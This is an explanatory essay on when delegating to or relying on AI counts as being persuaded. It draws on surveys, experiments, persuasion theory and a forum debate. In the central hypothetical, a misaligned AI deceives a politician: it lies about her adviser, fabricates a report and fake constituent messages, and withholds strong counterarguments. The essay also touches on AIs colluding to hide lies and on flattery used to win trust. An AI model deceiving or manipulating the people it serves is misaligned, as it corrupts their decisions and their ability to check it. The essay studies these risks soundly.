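# Delegation and Persuasion: When Relying on AI Counts as Being Influenced by It

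## What people hand over to AI systems, and the words for it

Delegating to AI means giving an artificial intelligence system authority to carry out a task or make a decision on one's behalf. For some years most people used such systems, chiefly large language models (programs that produce text in reply to a request), to answer questions and polish prose. Many now also use agents, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines as AI systems with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent can book a flight as well as recommend one. Philosophers, psychologists and people who work on AI risk disagree about whether an AI persuades a person who relies on it in these ways, influences her by some other route, or merely does as she asked.

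Because delegation is voluntary, it is difficult to say when it counts as being influenced. Suppose the owner of a bakery asks an agent to build her a website. She tells it what she sells and when she opens, and the agent decides everything else, including the layout, the tone of the text and the company that will process card payments. Several payment companies would have served her equally well, but this agent nearly always picks the same one. A *lean* is a tendency to favour one of several defensible options, and an agent's *discretion* is the set of choices its instructions leave open. Nobody argued with the owner about payment companies, and she got the website she wanted, but because of the agent's lean, her customers now pay through a firm she never chose.

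Leanings may appear in plain answers too. According to the subtitle of *Value Leakage* (2026), a language model's own values silently shape its answers. Part of the paper sorts models' reports about supposedly random picks by whether the models admit to bias.

Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Estimates of frequent use differ. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) puts daily chatbot use at 24% in February. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that polling by the research group Epoch AI with Ipsos found 8% using AI at least six days a week in March and 19% in August.

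People can use a chatbot without delegating to it. Better evidence of delegation comes from Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a July survey of 1,106 employed US adults. A fifth of them said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or redid only 5%, though in most tasks the AI still did only part of the work. Delegation is probably most extensive at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents there worked six times as many hours as employees did.

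### A ladder of use

These uses fall into a rough order, and at each step the person does less between the AI's output and the result.

A person delegates least when she asks an AI for a fact, such as a pharmacy's closing time or the year of a treaty. The AI supplies a belief, which she can usually check, and whatever she does with it is her own doing. When she asks for advice, the AI also weighs the considerations and recommends an option, but she still has to decide and act.

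She hands over more when she asks for a draft, such as a letter to her landlord. The AI writes it, she only corrects it, and anything she does not correct goes out under her name.

The next kind of agent acts subject to the user's approval. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) opens with an invented user, Maya. Before she finishes her morning coffee, her agent has written to her landlord, found a cheaper flight to a wedding, spotted a subscription she forgot to cancel and planned a dinner around ageing vegetables. Maya approves all four with a tap. Her approval is real, since she could have declined any of them, but it covers only what the agent showed her, and she never saw the other flights or dinners.

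At the highest level of delegation, the agent acts and nobody reviews the steps. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can let it run without approving each action. In data up to early 2026, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, and that the share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users still watched the agent, and interrupted it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. This suggests that they had replaced checking every step with stepping in when something looked wrong.

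The distinction between approved and unreviewed actions is less clear in practice, because reading takes time. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An employee in that position may have the power to approve every item but review only a sample.

The ladder also doesn't measure how much discretion the AI has. An unreviewed translation can leave less to the AI than a website that the client inspects page by page, because the source text largely fixes the translation. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) rated the AI's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5. Calculations, translations and simple questions scored lowest, and apps, websites, games and presentations were among the highest. The product also made a difference. A typical conversation that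 produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat and office products, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. The requests were similar, but in the longer exchange people had a dozen more chances to say what they wanted.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides a finer count, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which programming language to use. This division of labour is often comfortable, but the choice of the bakery's payment company could easily be treated as a detail of execution.

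### Consulting an adviser and authorising an agent

The largest gap on the ladder is between advice and action. An adviser's recommendation has no effect until the person who asked for it acts. Before then, she hears at least one option, can compare it with what she already thinks, and can decide against it. When she uses an agent, she grants the authority first, and the agent then makes the particular choices. By the time she learns of them, a payment may have cleared or a third party may have read an email. Wheeler and colleagues therefore treat delegating a whole task as a different act from taking advice.

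People also seem to look for different things in the two roles. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed each of them three AI advisers commenting on eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant ranked lower. The third argued from the participant's own values to the opposite conclusion. For example, it might tell someone who puts family before career to take a promotion because the money will let her look after her children.

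Asked which adviser they would rather consult, participants most often picked the one that shared their values but contradicted their decision (40% of choices, eight to ten percentage points ahead of the others). This makes sense, since an adviser who disagrees may point out something a person had missed and there is no harm in listening, whereas an agent that disagrees will act on its own conclusion. When Park and colleagues asked participants to choose among the same advisers for new tasks, preferences shifted towards the adviser that matched both their reasons and their decision, although no adviser became a consistent favourite. The difference in refusals was clearer. Participants could decline to use any of the three, and they did so in 12% of choices when the task was to consult the AI and 38% when it was to let the AI act. The tasks were hypothetical, so the results show what people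 say they would permit, and habits may form differently once people have an agent on their phone that works well.

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults about 45 uses of AI agents. Respondents often wrote that the AI could do much of the work as long as a human kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel than anything related to their health. As Maya's four taps suggest, how much control the final say gives a person depends on what is left to decide by then.

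### The vocabulary

People use several ordinary words to describe what passes between a person and an AI, and they often switch from one to another when arguing about it. All of these words apply first to dealings between humans.

*Influence* is the broadest term. One party influences another when its dispositions affect what the other believes, chooses or brings about, whether or not anyone intends it. If a man takes up running because his flatmate runs every morning, the flatmate has influenced him, even without ever mentioning running to him.

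*Persuasion* means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or choices through communication while leaving them free to refuse. A woman who talks her brother into seeing a dentist has persuaded him. The exact conditions are disputed, but most people would recognise a narrower and more respectable kind, *rational persuasion*, which works by giving honest reasons that the other person can inspect and reject. The woman uses rational persuasion if she points out that her brother's gum has been bleeding for a month.

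*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's judgment. For example, an estate agent manipulates a couple by inventing a rival buyer to hurry them into signing. Accounts differ on whether manipulation must be hidden, intended or harmful. The agent's lie is all three, so this example can't show which of those conditions are necessary.

*Delegation* between people looks much like delegation to software. When a couple gives a caterer a budget, a guest list and authority to arrange the wedding dinner, the caterer decides whatever the budget and list leave open, such as whether to serve lamb or fish.

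The last group of words concerns the person who depends on someone else. *Reliance* is acting on the assumption that a person or system will perform, whatever one feels about it. A commuter who plans her morning around a bus company she despises relies on that company. *Trust* is an attitude that usually makes a person willing to rely on someone or something without checking. A father who leaves his daughter with her grandmother and does not phone trusts the grandmother. *Deference* is adopting another's judgment because it is theirs, not because one has weighed the reasons. A patient who believes his knee needs an operation solely because the surgeon thinks so defers to the surgeon.

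Trust and reliance are the easiest of these to confuse, and researchers who measure them have had to distinguish them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as a feeling about a system and reliance as observable behaviour, and they note that a person may have to rely on a system she does not trust much. People may also trust a system without fully relying on it. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, had 56 participants from a technical university in Milan judge an AI's answers about short videos, rate their trust, and say whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it and check the output, or delegate fully. Trust strongly predicted the choice, but participants chose to check in 58.7% of the 392 trials. Even in the trials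 where they gave the highest possible trust rating, they preferred checking to full delegation by 37 to 27. These were intentions stated by young engineers who are used to doubting such systems, and a busier or less technical group might check less.

### Five cases

Definitions like these are easy to accept in the abstract, and difficulties appear only when someone applies them to particular people. This section uses five people as examples.

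A debater is preparing to speak against a congestion charge in her city. She asks an AI for the best arguments for the charge, reads them, looks up two of the cited studies, and changes her mind. She could see all the arguments and evidence that persuaded her, and she could have rejected them.

An analyst who has to find out whether a training programme raised wages gives an AI agent the data and the question. There are several respectable ways to handle the missing records and pick a comparison group, and they do not all give the same answer. The agent chooses among them, and the analyst finds nothing wrong with the result and signs the report. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) points out that a scientific question rarely determines a unique analysis, and that AI agents do not simply execute a fixed plan. Prior beliefs can affect which analyses someone tries and which result they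 report. The analyst's report may therefore depend on the agent's leanings, even though no one tried to convince him of anything.

The minister asks an AI whether to order an evacuation before a storm, and it recommends that she do so. She does not ask for its reasons and would not have time to review them. She gives the order because the AI's advice has usually been right. Unlike the analyst, she makes the decision herself, but she takes the judgment behind it entirely from the AI. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether deferring to a competent AI in this way counts as persuasion.

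A shopper tells an agent to buy a washing machine below a certain price, and two days later a working machine arrives. She never sees the other machines that met her conditions, so she has no reason to wonder why the agent chose this one. Shoppers like her are still few. In *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, Rijo (2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people by the public-relations firm Channel V Media, which found that 8% of US adults were using AI agents and 40% were willing to let agents act for them. In *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more*, Hale (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Accenture in which one consumer in ten already trusted agents to complete purchases without approval. Both firms advise businesses, so their surveys should be read with some caution, but the gap between 8% and 40% suggests that use could grow considerably.

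The companion's user talks every evening to a chatbot that a company sells as a friend. Over some months he has begun to bring it decisions that he used to take to his sister, and he feels uneasy when he cannot reach it. On the surface, his reliance is as voluntary as the shopper's, but the company designed the chatbot to make him depend on it this way. Milder forms of this worry are common among users of ordinary language models. In the survey by Rainie and Anderson, 39% said they were growing too dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% said they had felt manipulated.

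## The disagreement over whether deferring to a competent AI is persuasion

A January 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI risk, discusses a case similar to that of the minister who orders an evacuation because an AI recommended it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is about AIs that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Its writer had run tabletop exercises based on AI 2027, a well-known forecast of AI development. Players in these exercises must decide how persuasive the AIs are once they outperform people at every remote job and have made AI research a hundred times faster. The writer thought most players underestimated how persuasive such AIs would be.

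To explain why, the writer imagines a busy politician whose AI has usually been right. She once dismissed its warnings about an infrastructure bill, and her state spent $40 million on emergency repairs while her approval rating collapsed. The AI spent hours helping her recover, and she learned to listen when it pushed back. Now it falsely tells her that her longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Over the next month, other evidence arrives. Her chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work. She reads a think tank report, fabricated by the AI, with graphs purporting to show that his foreign-policy suggestions were consistently misguided. Her inbox fills with messages about an issue he told her to ignore, some of them from constituents who do not exist. When she asks the AI for the evidence against its claim, it gives her the weakest counterarguments available.

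She might remember times when the AI was wrong and become very uncertain. Even then, the writer thinks, she would defer to the AI because it is her most capable adviser. More often she would not stop to question the claim, because nothing would distinguish it from all the other surprising things the AI had told her that were true. The writer predicts that AIs could get most people to do something slightly crazy, and that this would be enough, but does not expect them to convince anyone that 1+1=3.

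### Why it would pay to believe the AI

People who imagine a very persuasive AI tend to picture a salesman. The writer calls this the wrong picture, because a customer has reason to be wary of a salesman, whereas someone with a highly capable AI will usually do better by believing it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People trust advisers who have been right and useful, and a powerful AI will have a better record than anyone else they consult.
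2. The AI also selects and summarises what they read, and it advises the people around them, so it shapes the evidence they would use to check it.
3. People who distrust the AI work more slowly than those who trust it, and lose out to them.
4. Most people will therefore believe the AI without much checking, and it can plant a few false beliefs among a great many true ones.

In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) thinks most persuasion works by giving people true evidence that an action is in their interest, so he also rejects the idea that persuasion is a dark art. He compares a persuader to a market maker, a trader who is always ready to buy and sell shares and profits from the difference in price, while everyone who deals with him gains too. An AI could be extremely good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the user, and could then persuade the user honestly. But a politician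 gains nothing if an AI deceives her into turning against a loyal adviser. She benefits from her general habit of believing the AI, which harms her only on the rare occasions when it lies.

Suppose the AI tells her 200 surprising things in a year and one of them is a lie. If she investigates 20 of them at random, she has a 10% chance of picking the lie. The writer similarly argues, without numbers, that the AI needs to succeed only occasionally, while people may have to be constantly vigilant.

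People do not check claims at random. A sensible politician would look into an accusation against a longtime adviser, and she could simply ask him. The second premise is meant to address this objection. The writer expects that if someone harmed by a lie came to her office to protest, she would treat the protest as one argument against many, and points to how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. The comparison is imperfect, since the executives had a financial stake in the falsehood and the politician would presumably want to know the truth about her own staff. Still, she would be weighing the adviser's word against a month of evidence from apparently separate sources.

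The first premise is plausible, but repeated contact does not always make an AI more convincing. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, tried to persuade people taking an online quiz to choose certain answers, some right and some wrong. It became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders did not. But the AI's role was closer to the salesman's, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that has done good work for a year.

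The third premise has the least support. The writer compares wary users to companies that slow themselves down by constraining their employees, but a bank that dropped its controls on traders would be faster only for a while. Users can also choose something between trusting an AI and checking everything it does, as the experienced Claude Code users did when they stopped approving each step but interrupted the agent more often.

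According to a footnote in the post, the blogger Dynomight had changed his mind in the same direction because AIs would have so much time and trust. He listed five mistakes in his earlier thinking, and now believed that people are very persuadable, the AI would be everywhere, it could be totally honest and candid, opting out would be painful, and everyone else would be using it. An AI with these advantages might not need to lie. The LessWrong writer similarly suspects that an AI could often get its way by highlighting some pieces of evidence and ignoring others.

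### The reply: a temptation to defer

One commenter under the post found the story plausible only if the AI was superintelligent (far better than any human) at either persuasion or decision-making. Otherwise, the commenter expected, with low confidence, that AIs would have roughly the influence that human technical advisers have now. Such advisers are often somewhat misaligned themselves, since they may exaggerate the threats their field studies or have political biases. Politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, which does harm but has not destroyed democracies, and the commenter would not call the advisers "extremely persuasive".

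The writer answered that two things have limited the damage. A biased human adviser struggles to influence many decision-makers, and the decision-makers have still done nearly all the important thinking about whether the advice is true, what the adviser's incentives are and what its critics say. Strong AIs would weaken both protections. The writer expects them to act as both executive assistant and trusted adviser, so the AI giving the advice would also summarise the documents and conversations where a politician might have come across an objection.

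The point about reach seems the stronger of the two. The biases of human advisers partly cancel out, as when a defence specialist who overstates a threat argues with a treasury official who overstates the cost of meeting it. If both officials take their views from the same model, the politician may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. In the writer's example, six other sources corroborate the lie about the adviser, all of which trace back to the same AI. The point about who does the thinking is less clear, because politicians already rely on their staff to summarise papers and decide who gets a meeting.

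The commenter also asked what AIs might convince people of that would be catastrophic and that human advisers would not have brought about anyway. The writer had no specific guess, but suggested a series of fairly harmless decisions that add up to a catastrophe, such as distrusting or firing certain human advisers. This is rather vague for such a serious prediction, though if the danger lies in many small decisions, it would be hard to name one in advance.

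By the end of the exchange, the commenter agreed that people would probably feel a strong urge to defer to AIs as capable as the writer had in mind. The commenter called this a "temptation to defer on every strategy question due to AI competence" and thought it odd to put persuasion in the title of a post that hardly depended on AIs' persuasive abilities. On this view, the problem to worry about is how to build policy and strategy advisers that people can safely defer to once events move too fast to follow.

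Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that the first AIs people defer to need not be perfectly aligned or perfectly wise, provided they are good enough to help improve their successors. They should remain corrigible, meaning that they let some group of people or some human process correct them, and they should help to refine that property in later generations. They must also be competent and wise enough to avoid catastrophically bad choices. How well an AI speaks does not determine whether it meets these conditions.

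### What is only a matter of words

The writer uses the word "persuasion" for the influence a competent AI would have over leaders who defer to it, and the commenter does not, so part of their dispute is about vocabulary. Both think that a sufficiently capable AI would tempt leaders to defer to it, and neither thinks it would have to be eloquent. The writer said the AI might not need to be that good at persuasion, because so much of its influence would come from its record of success and its control over information.

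Other writers on AI persuasion draw the boundary in different places. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, counts only rational persuasion and treats manipulation, which works by deceit, as something different. By this standard, the AI manipulates the politician, and the minister is not persuaded either, because she never asks for reasons. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses "persuasion" for a loose family of abilities to shift people's beliefs, feelings or attention to get them to do what one wants. This explicitly includes deception and relationship-building, so the politician's case clearly counts. The minister's case is harder to place, because her AI may have no aim beyond answering her question.

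People working on AI risk already used "persuasion" in this broad sense in 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. They applied the word to two different systems, only the first of which had to overcome resistance. The first was an AI so charismatic that a person who knew it might be lying would talk to it and come away trusting it above other sources for days. The second was an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that its user began to consult it on questions where she could not tell whether it was right, and let it filter her news.

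They also had a reason to take the assistant seriously. Short conversations with untrusted strangers seldom change how people act in important ways, but friends and partners have far more time and probably far more effect, and an assistant would have as much time as they do. It was still unclear whether the assistant's influence was a separate danger or just one way for badly aligned AI to cause harm. Some readers thought the focus on trusted chatbots was too exotic, and worried more about AI making censorship cheaper and propaganda more effective.

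### What depends on the facts

The writer and the commenter also differ over how capable the AIs in question will be, which clearer wording would not settle. AI 2027 numbers its fictional AIs in order of ability. The commenter thought the writer was describing systems between Agent-4 and Agent-5, but said they usually had in mind systems between Agent-3 and Agent-4. A politician may be able to treat one of the weaker systems as one more biased expert. But the writer would be surprised if the stronger abilities arrived too late to matter, since they could still affect decisions made while AI was improving very quickly.

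They may also disagree about how far persuasive skill can be separated from competence. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AIs with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AIs were more persuasive even when the experts chose the issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. AIs also raised nearly three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and length. A good adviser also supplies a lot of relevant information quickly. If this is most of what makes an AI persuasive, developers could not easily make it less persuasive without making it less useful, and the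 commenter's distinction between persuasive skill and competence becomes harder to apply.

An AI sometimes gains influence without any extra skill. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the other side. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed their partner was a chatbot and others believed it was a human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Participants tended to think an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. They were not deferring to it as a superior adviser. The topics were minor, though, and a politician might argue harder about whether her adviser is loyal.

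None of these experiments shows what happens after months of successful advice. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) contrasts the strong experimental results with the lack of evidence that AIs are persuading people on a similar scale in the real world. That lack of evidence counts more against the picture of AI as a salesman than against the LessWrong post, in which a politician comes to trust her AI through years of ordinary work. But it doesn't support the post either, and the kind of influence the post describes would be hard to see from outside.

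Another factual question is whether decision-makers will still be able to check what AIs tell them. The commenter thought the comparison with human advisers would fail if leaders could no longer understand their situation, even with the help of advisers who argued against each other, and if the simple default actions became catastrophic. The second condition matters because a leader who cannot follow the arguments can often wait or leave things as they are, if that is safe. The minister facing a storm has no time to examine the AI's reasons and no safe way to delay, so she is already in the position the commenter fears, though only for an afternoon.

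Competing AIs might help by exposing each other's lies, though the writer sees this as a shaky reason for hope. AIs with different goals might still collude, or might not be in a position to notice each other's lies. If they argued in front of the politician, she might learn to distrust both or just pick a favourite. The commenter is more optimistic about developers, and suspects that companies would not let AIs say what they liked on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned. The writer agrees that companies would try to prevent this but is unsure they would succeed, particularly if training turns out to be a poor way of controlling what AIs do.

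People do not always check what an AI tells them, even when they easily could. Another reader of the post brought up a British case in which police banned Israeli fans from a football match. Their decision cited an earlier visit by the team that an AI had made up. Nobody had argued the police into this belief, and the AI was plainly not superintelligent. The error came to light and the local police chief resigned, but only after the decision had been made.

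### An honest adviser that is wrong

The politician's AI lies to her deliberately, but an AI that shares its users' aims and sincerely reports its conclusions could also mislead them. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026) gives a reason to expect this. Many people hope that aligned AIs will help to align the next generation and guide humanity through the arrival of more powerful systems, but the worry is that by default they will be too bad at philosophical reasoning to do this well. High-level strategy is similarly difficult, because there is little or no real-world feedback on the answers and developers have to depend on human judgments of them. However, strategy may be easier to improve, because it is clearer what good strategy would be.

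Moral philosophy is one area where an honest adviser could go wrong. If a developer trains a model using professional philosophers' grades of its arguments, the model learns to produce arguments that philosophers find convincing, whether or not the arguments are sound. A cracked bridge may expose a bad engineering argument, but there is no equivalent test for a mistaken theory of what people owe to future generations. The developer might penalise the model whenever it convinces people of something provably false, hoping that it will also become less persuasive when it is wrong about questions that nobody can settle by proof. But the training may well not generalise this way.

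An AI's success at other work makes this problem worse. The politician came to trust her AI after repair costs showed it had been right about an infrastructure bill, and then relied on that trust when judging a colleague's loyalty. Similarly, people whose AI has been right about their tax returns and medical symptoms may start to believe it about ethics or long-term strategy, where those successes are much weaker evidence. If most of them consult the same few models, they may all make the same mistake, and few people will be left who reached a different view on their own.

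The commenter's call for trustworthy advisers also covers this danger, since an adviser with good intentions but bad judgment is not safe to follow. Simon's definition of persuasion has an odder result. An honest AI that gives its reasons for a mistaken moral theory persuades people of it, because they could have inspected and rejected those reasons, but the AI that uses fabricated evidence to turn the politician against her adviser does not persuade her.

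## What persuasion is and whether it covers reliance

Scholars of communication, like writers on AI, disagree about what counts as persuasion. Daniel O'Keefe, whose textbook Worthington summarises in *What is Persuasion?*, defines it narrowly as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication", where the other person has some measure of freedom. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) defines it much more broadly, as any change in attitude that results from exposure to a communication.

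O'Keefe looked for what the cases that nearly everyone would call persuasion have in common, without intending the result as a strict test. He found four shared features: there is a message, its sender aims to change someone's mind, the mind does change, and the other person is free to refuse. The sender's aim is included because "persuaded" normally implies that the person meant to do it, which is why someone who didn't mean to might say she "accidentally persuaded" a friend to take a course.

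Each condition excludes something. Pushing a flatmate downstairs towards a dirty kitchen isn't persuasion, because it involves no message. If a woman threatens to evict her flatmate for not lending her a textbook, the flatmate has so little freedom that Worthington treats the case as borderline. Miller and Levine, in *Persuasion*, require "private acceptance", which excludes someone who only goes along outwardly. An example in another textbook chapter, also called *Persuasion*, shows most clearly why persuasion requires an aim. Someone walks through a student lounge, sees a person asleep on a couch and decides to take a nap. The sleeper has influenced the passer-by, but it would be strange to call this persuasion.

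### The debater, the analyst and the minister

The wide definition covers the debater who changed her mind about the congestion charge, because she read a message and was free to reject it. O'Keefe's narrow definition, read strictly, excludes her, even though hers looks like the easiest case. She asked for the best arguments for the charge because she was preparing to speak against it, and nothing suggests that the AI was trying to convert her. It would have done its job equally well if she had gone on opposing the charge. Most people would probably still say that the AI, or perhaps the arguments, persuaded her.

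The analyst also receives a message, the agent's report, and comes to believe what it says about the training programme and wages. This counts as persuasion under the wide definition because his attitude changed after a communication. But the agent's influence came from its decision about how to handle the missing records, and the definition misses that because the analyst never had an opinion about it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, agents assigned opposing beliefs explored several analyses and then tended to report one that suited their assigned belief. This is a little like building a case, but the agents chose the analysis before anyone read the result. The analyst is free to reject the report, but he doesn't know that there were other defensible analyses he might have preferred.

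The AI's message to the minister may be a single sentence recommending an evacuation. If it leads her to think she should order one, her case meets the wide definition. Nobody forces her, so she has the "measure of freedom" that O'Keefe requires, even if she has no time to look for grounds to refuse. Her case meets the narrow definition if the AI was trying to change her mind, but not if it was only answering her question, and Simon's definition excludes it either way.

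Neither definition covers the bakery owner's payment company. She formed no attitude towards it, because she never thought about it.

### The argument that reliance is persuasion

On a more ambitious argument, all reliance on AI is a product of persuasion. The argument starts from the premise that persuasion is a change of attitude through communication. Someone who relies on an AI thinks it is reliable, but she once did not. The AI's outputs changed her mind, and these are communications, so the AI persuaded her that it is reliable. If this is right, the AI had already persuaded the minister of its reliability before she asked it about the storm.

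The argument needs the wide definition of persuasion, since an AI can earn a good reputation without trying to. The argument also assumes that people who rely on an AI think well of it, and some do not. A clerk whose employer replaces the booking system with an AI relies on the AI from the first morning, whatever he thinks of it. Others think well of an AI because a colleague recommended it, in which case the colleague persuaded them.

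The most serious objection concerns the AI's outputs. Suppose a woman hangs a thermometer outside her window. Over the winter she notices that puddles freeze when it reads below zero, and that it roughly matches the forecast. By spring she uses it to choose her children's coats without stepping outside. The readings changed her attitude to the thermometer, but it would be odd to say that the thermometer persuaded her it was accurate. Each reading was about the temperature. She trusts the thermometer because she found for herself that its readings matched the weather.

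The minister could say the same about her AI. It told her about rivers and wind speeds, and it usually turned out to be right. Each answer was a message, but the track record is evidence about the AI that she gathered by comparing its answers with what happened.

This seems right where the user has checked the record, but people can also trust an AI because it compliments them or sounds confident, which a thermometer can't do. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists politeness, flattery and frequent agreement with the user among the features that help a model build trust and rapport. If a man trusts a chatbot because it is courteous and praises his ideas, its communication has won him over, and its record has little to do with it. Some records are also hard to check. The woman can open the window, but a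 tenant who asks an AI to interpret a clause in his lease may never learn whether it was right, and may judge it by how well it writes.

So the argument works only for some users, depending on how they came to trust the AI. It doesn't show that reliance in general results from persuasion.

### Source credibility and the elaboration likelihood model

Someone who thinks the minister's AI did persuade her can reply that a speaker's credibility is a recognised part of persuasion. *Artificial Influence* (2023) cites 1953 work by the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, who included the communicator's trustworthiness among the things that make persuasion effective. Credibility has its best-known role in Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, which *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) describes in detail before criticising it.

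"Elaboration" here means thinking about the information that bears on an issue. How much people do it depends on things like whether the issue affects them personally and how much they enjoy thinking. When they do a lot of it, persuasion takes the *central route*, and they accept or reject a message mainly by weighing its arguments. When they do little, it takes the *peripheral route*, and they go by a cue such as the speaker's expertise, using a simple rule like "experts are right". The two routes are the ends of a continuum, so both may have some effect at once. As people think harder, arguments generally count for more and cues for less. Petty and Cacioppo expect attitudes formed by the central route to last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better.

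On this model, the debater took the central route and the minister took the peripheral one. The minister cared a great deal about getting the decision right but had no time to think it through. A First Look, a study site for communication theory, notes that source credibility matters to people who are unable to elaborate as well as to those who are unmotivated. Her case would then be an ordinary example of persuasion, despite the absence of reasons.

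This reply shows how an AI's credibility could help its recommendation persuade the minister to evacuate, which is a narrower claim than the one the thermometer example was meant to refute. It doesn't show that the AI persuaded her it was credible, since she may have learned that from its record. People leave a building when a firefighter tells them to partly because of his uniform, but he doesn't have to persuade them that firefighters understand fires.

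The reply is also awkward because it seems to imply that a reading from a thermometer with a good record persuades its owner that it is cold, just as a recommendation from a source with a good record persuades the minister. Anyone who wants to count only the minister's case as persuasion needs another difference between the two, and the obvious candidate is that an AI might be trying to change someone's mind.

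Kruglanski and Thompson reject the division into two routes. They argue that facts about a source and arguments in a message are functionally equivalent kinds of evidence from which people draw conclusions. The minister could reach the same conclusion from "this AI is usually right about storms, and it says to evacuate" as from "the river will pass the top of the flood wall by midnight", and she could examine either carefully or carelessly. If they are right, following a good record is not inherently a lesser form of thinking than following an argument. It is also harder to insist that a track record can't persuade because it is evidence, since arguments also persuade by being evidence. But their theory is about how the listener reaches her conclusion, and it leaves open whether persuasion requires something to be trying to lead her there.

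### Believing the claim and believing the source

An AI can persuade someone that a particular claim is true, which is persuasion about *content*, or that the AI itself is worth believing, which is persuasion about the *source*. The debater could find one of her AI's arguments good even if she considered the AI mediocre. The minister accepts the claim about the evacuation only because of what she already believes about the AI. The debater has one new opinion about traffic, but someone newly convinced that an AI is wise about policy is likely to accept its later recommendations too.

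Both kinds of belief show up when researchers ask people why they changed an answer. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions, read an AI's analysis and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, although all but one of the models also did some harm. Some participants said they had deferred to the analysis because they saw it as a reliable or expert source. Others had focused on a detail the AI emphasised or a bad outcome it made vivid. The two sorts of explanation are clearly different, although the proportion of people giving each would mean little because people are not always good at identifying why they changed their minds.

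Yazan and colleagues measured attitudes and decisions separately. They asked 407 people in Britain to consider a fictional city that wanted to build a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation. They then talked to an AI assistant that presented counterarguments without telling them what to do, and answered both questions again. The researchers varied the assistant's style, sometimes making it warm, with praise and emojis, and sometimes having it explain its points through the participant's job or hobbies.

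The plain assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal references made it about seven points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, though adding both largely restored the effect. The assistant's style did not detectably change what people decided. With each style, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it. Yazan and colleagues count this as reliance, by which they mean following an AI's advice in a decision.

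They conclude that persuasion and reliance respond to different things. The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong, because a small shift in confidence may not be enough to turn a yes into a no. Some of the people who rejected the budget may also have found the counterarguments convincing, in which case the assistant persuaded them on the substance and they were not deferring to it. A side result bears more directly on the argument that reliance is persuasion, because it suggests that people can rely on an AI without thinking well of it. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more often.

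### Whether an AI can aim to persuade

If an aim separates the minister's AI from a thermometer, it matters whether an AI can have one. *Artificial Influence*, by Burtell and Woodside, avoids the question by defining AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. They accept that persuasion between people usually requires intent. But they think an AI may change beliefs in ways its designers never planned, and that it is hard to know whether to attribute the result to the system's own intent. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who talked with the company's language model LaMDA in 2022 and became convinced that it was sentient, which Google had not intended.

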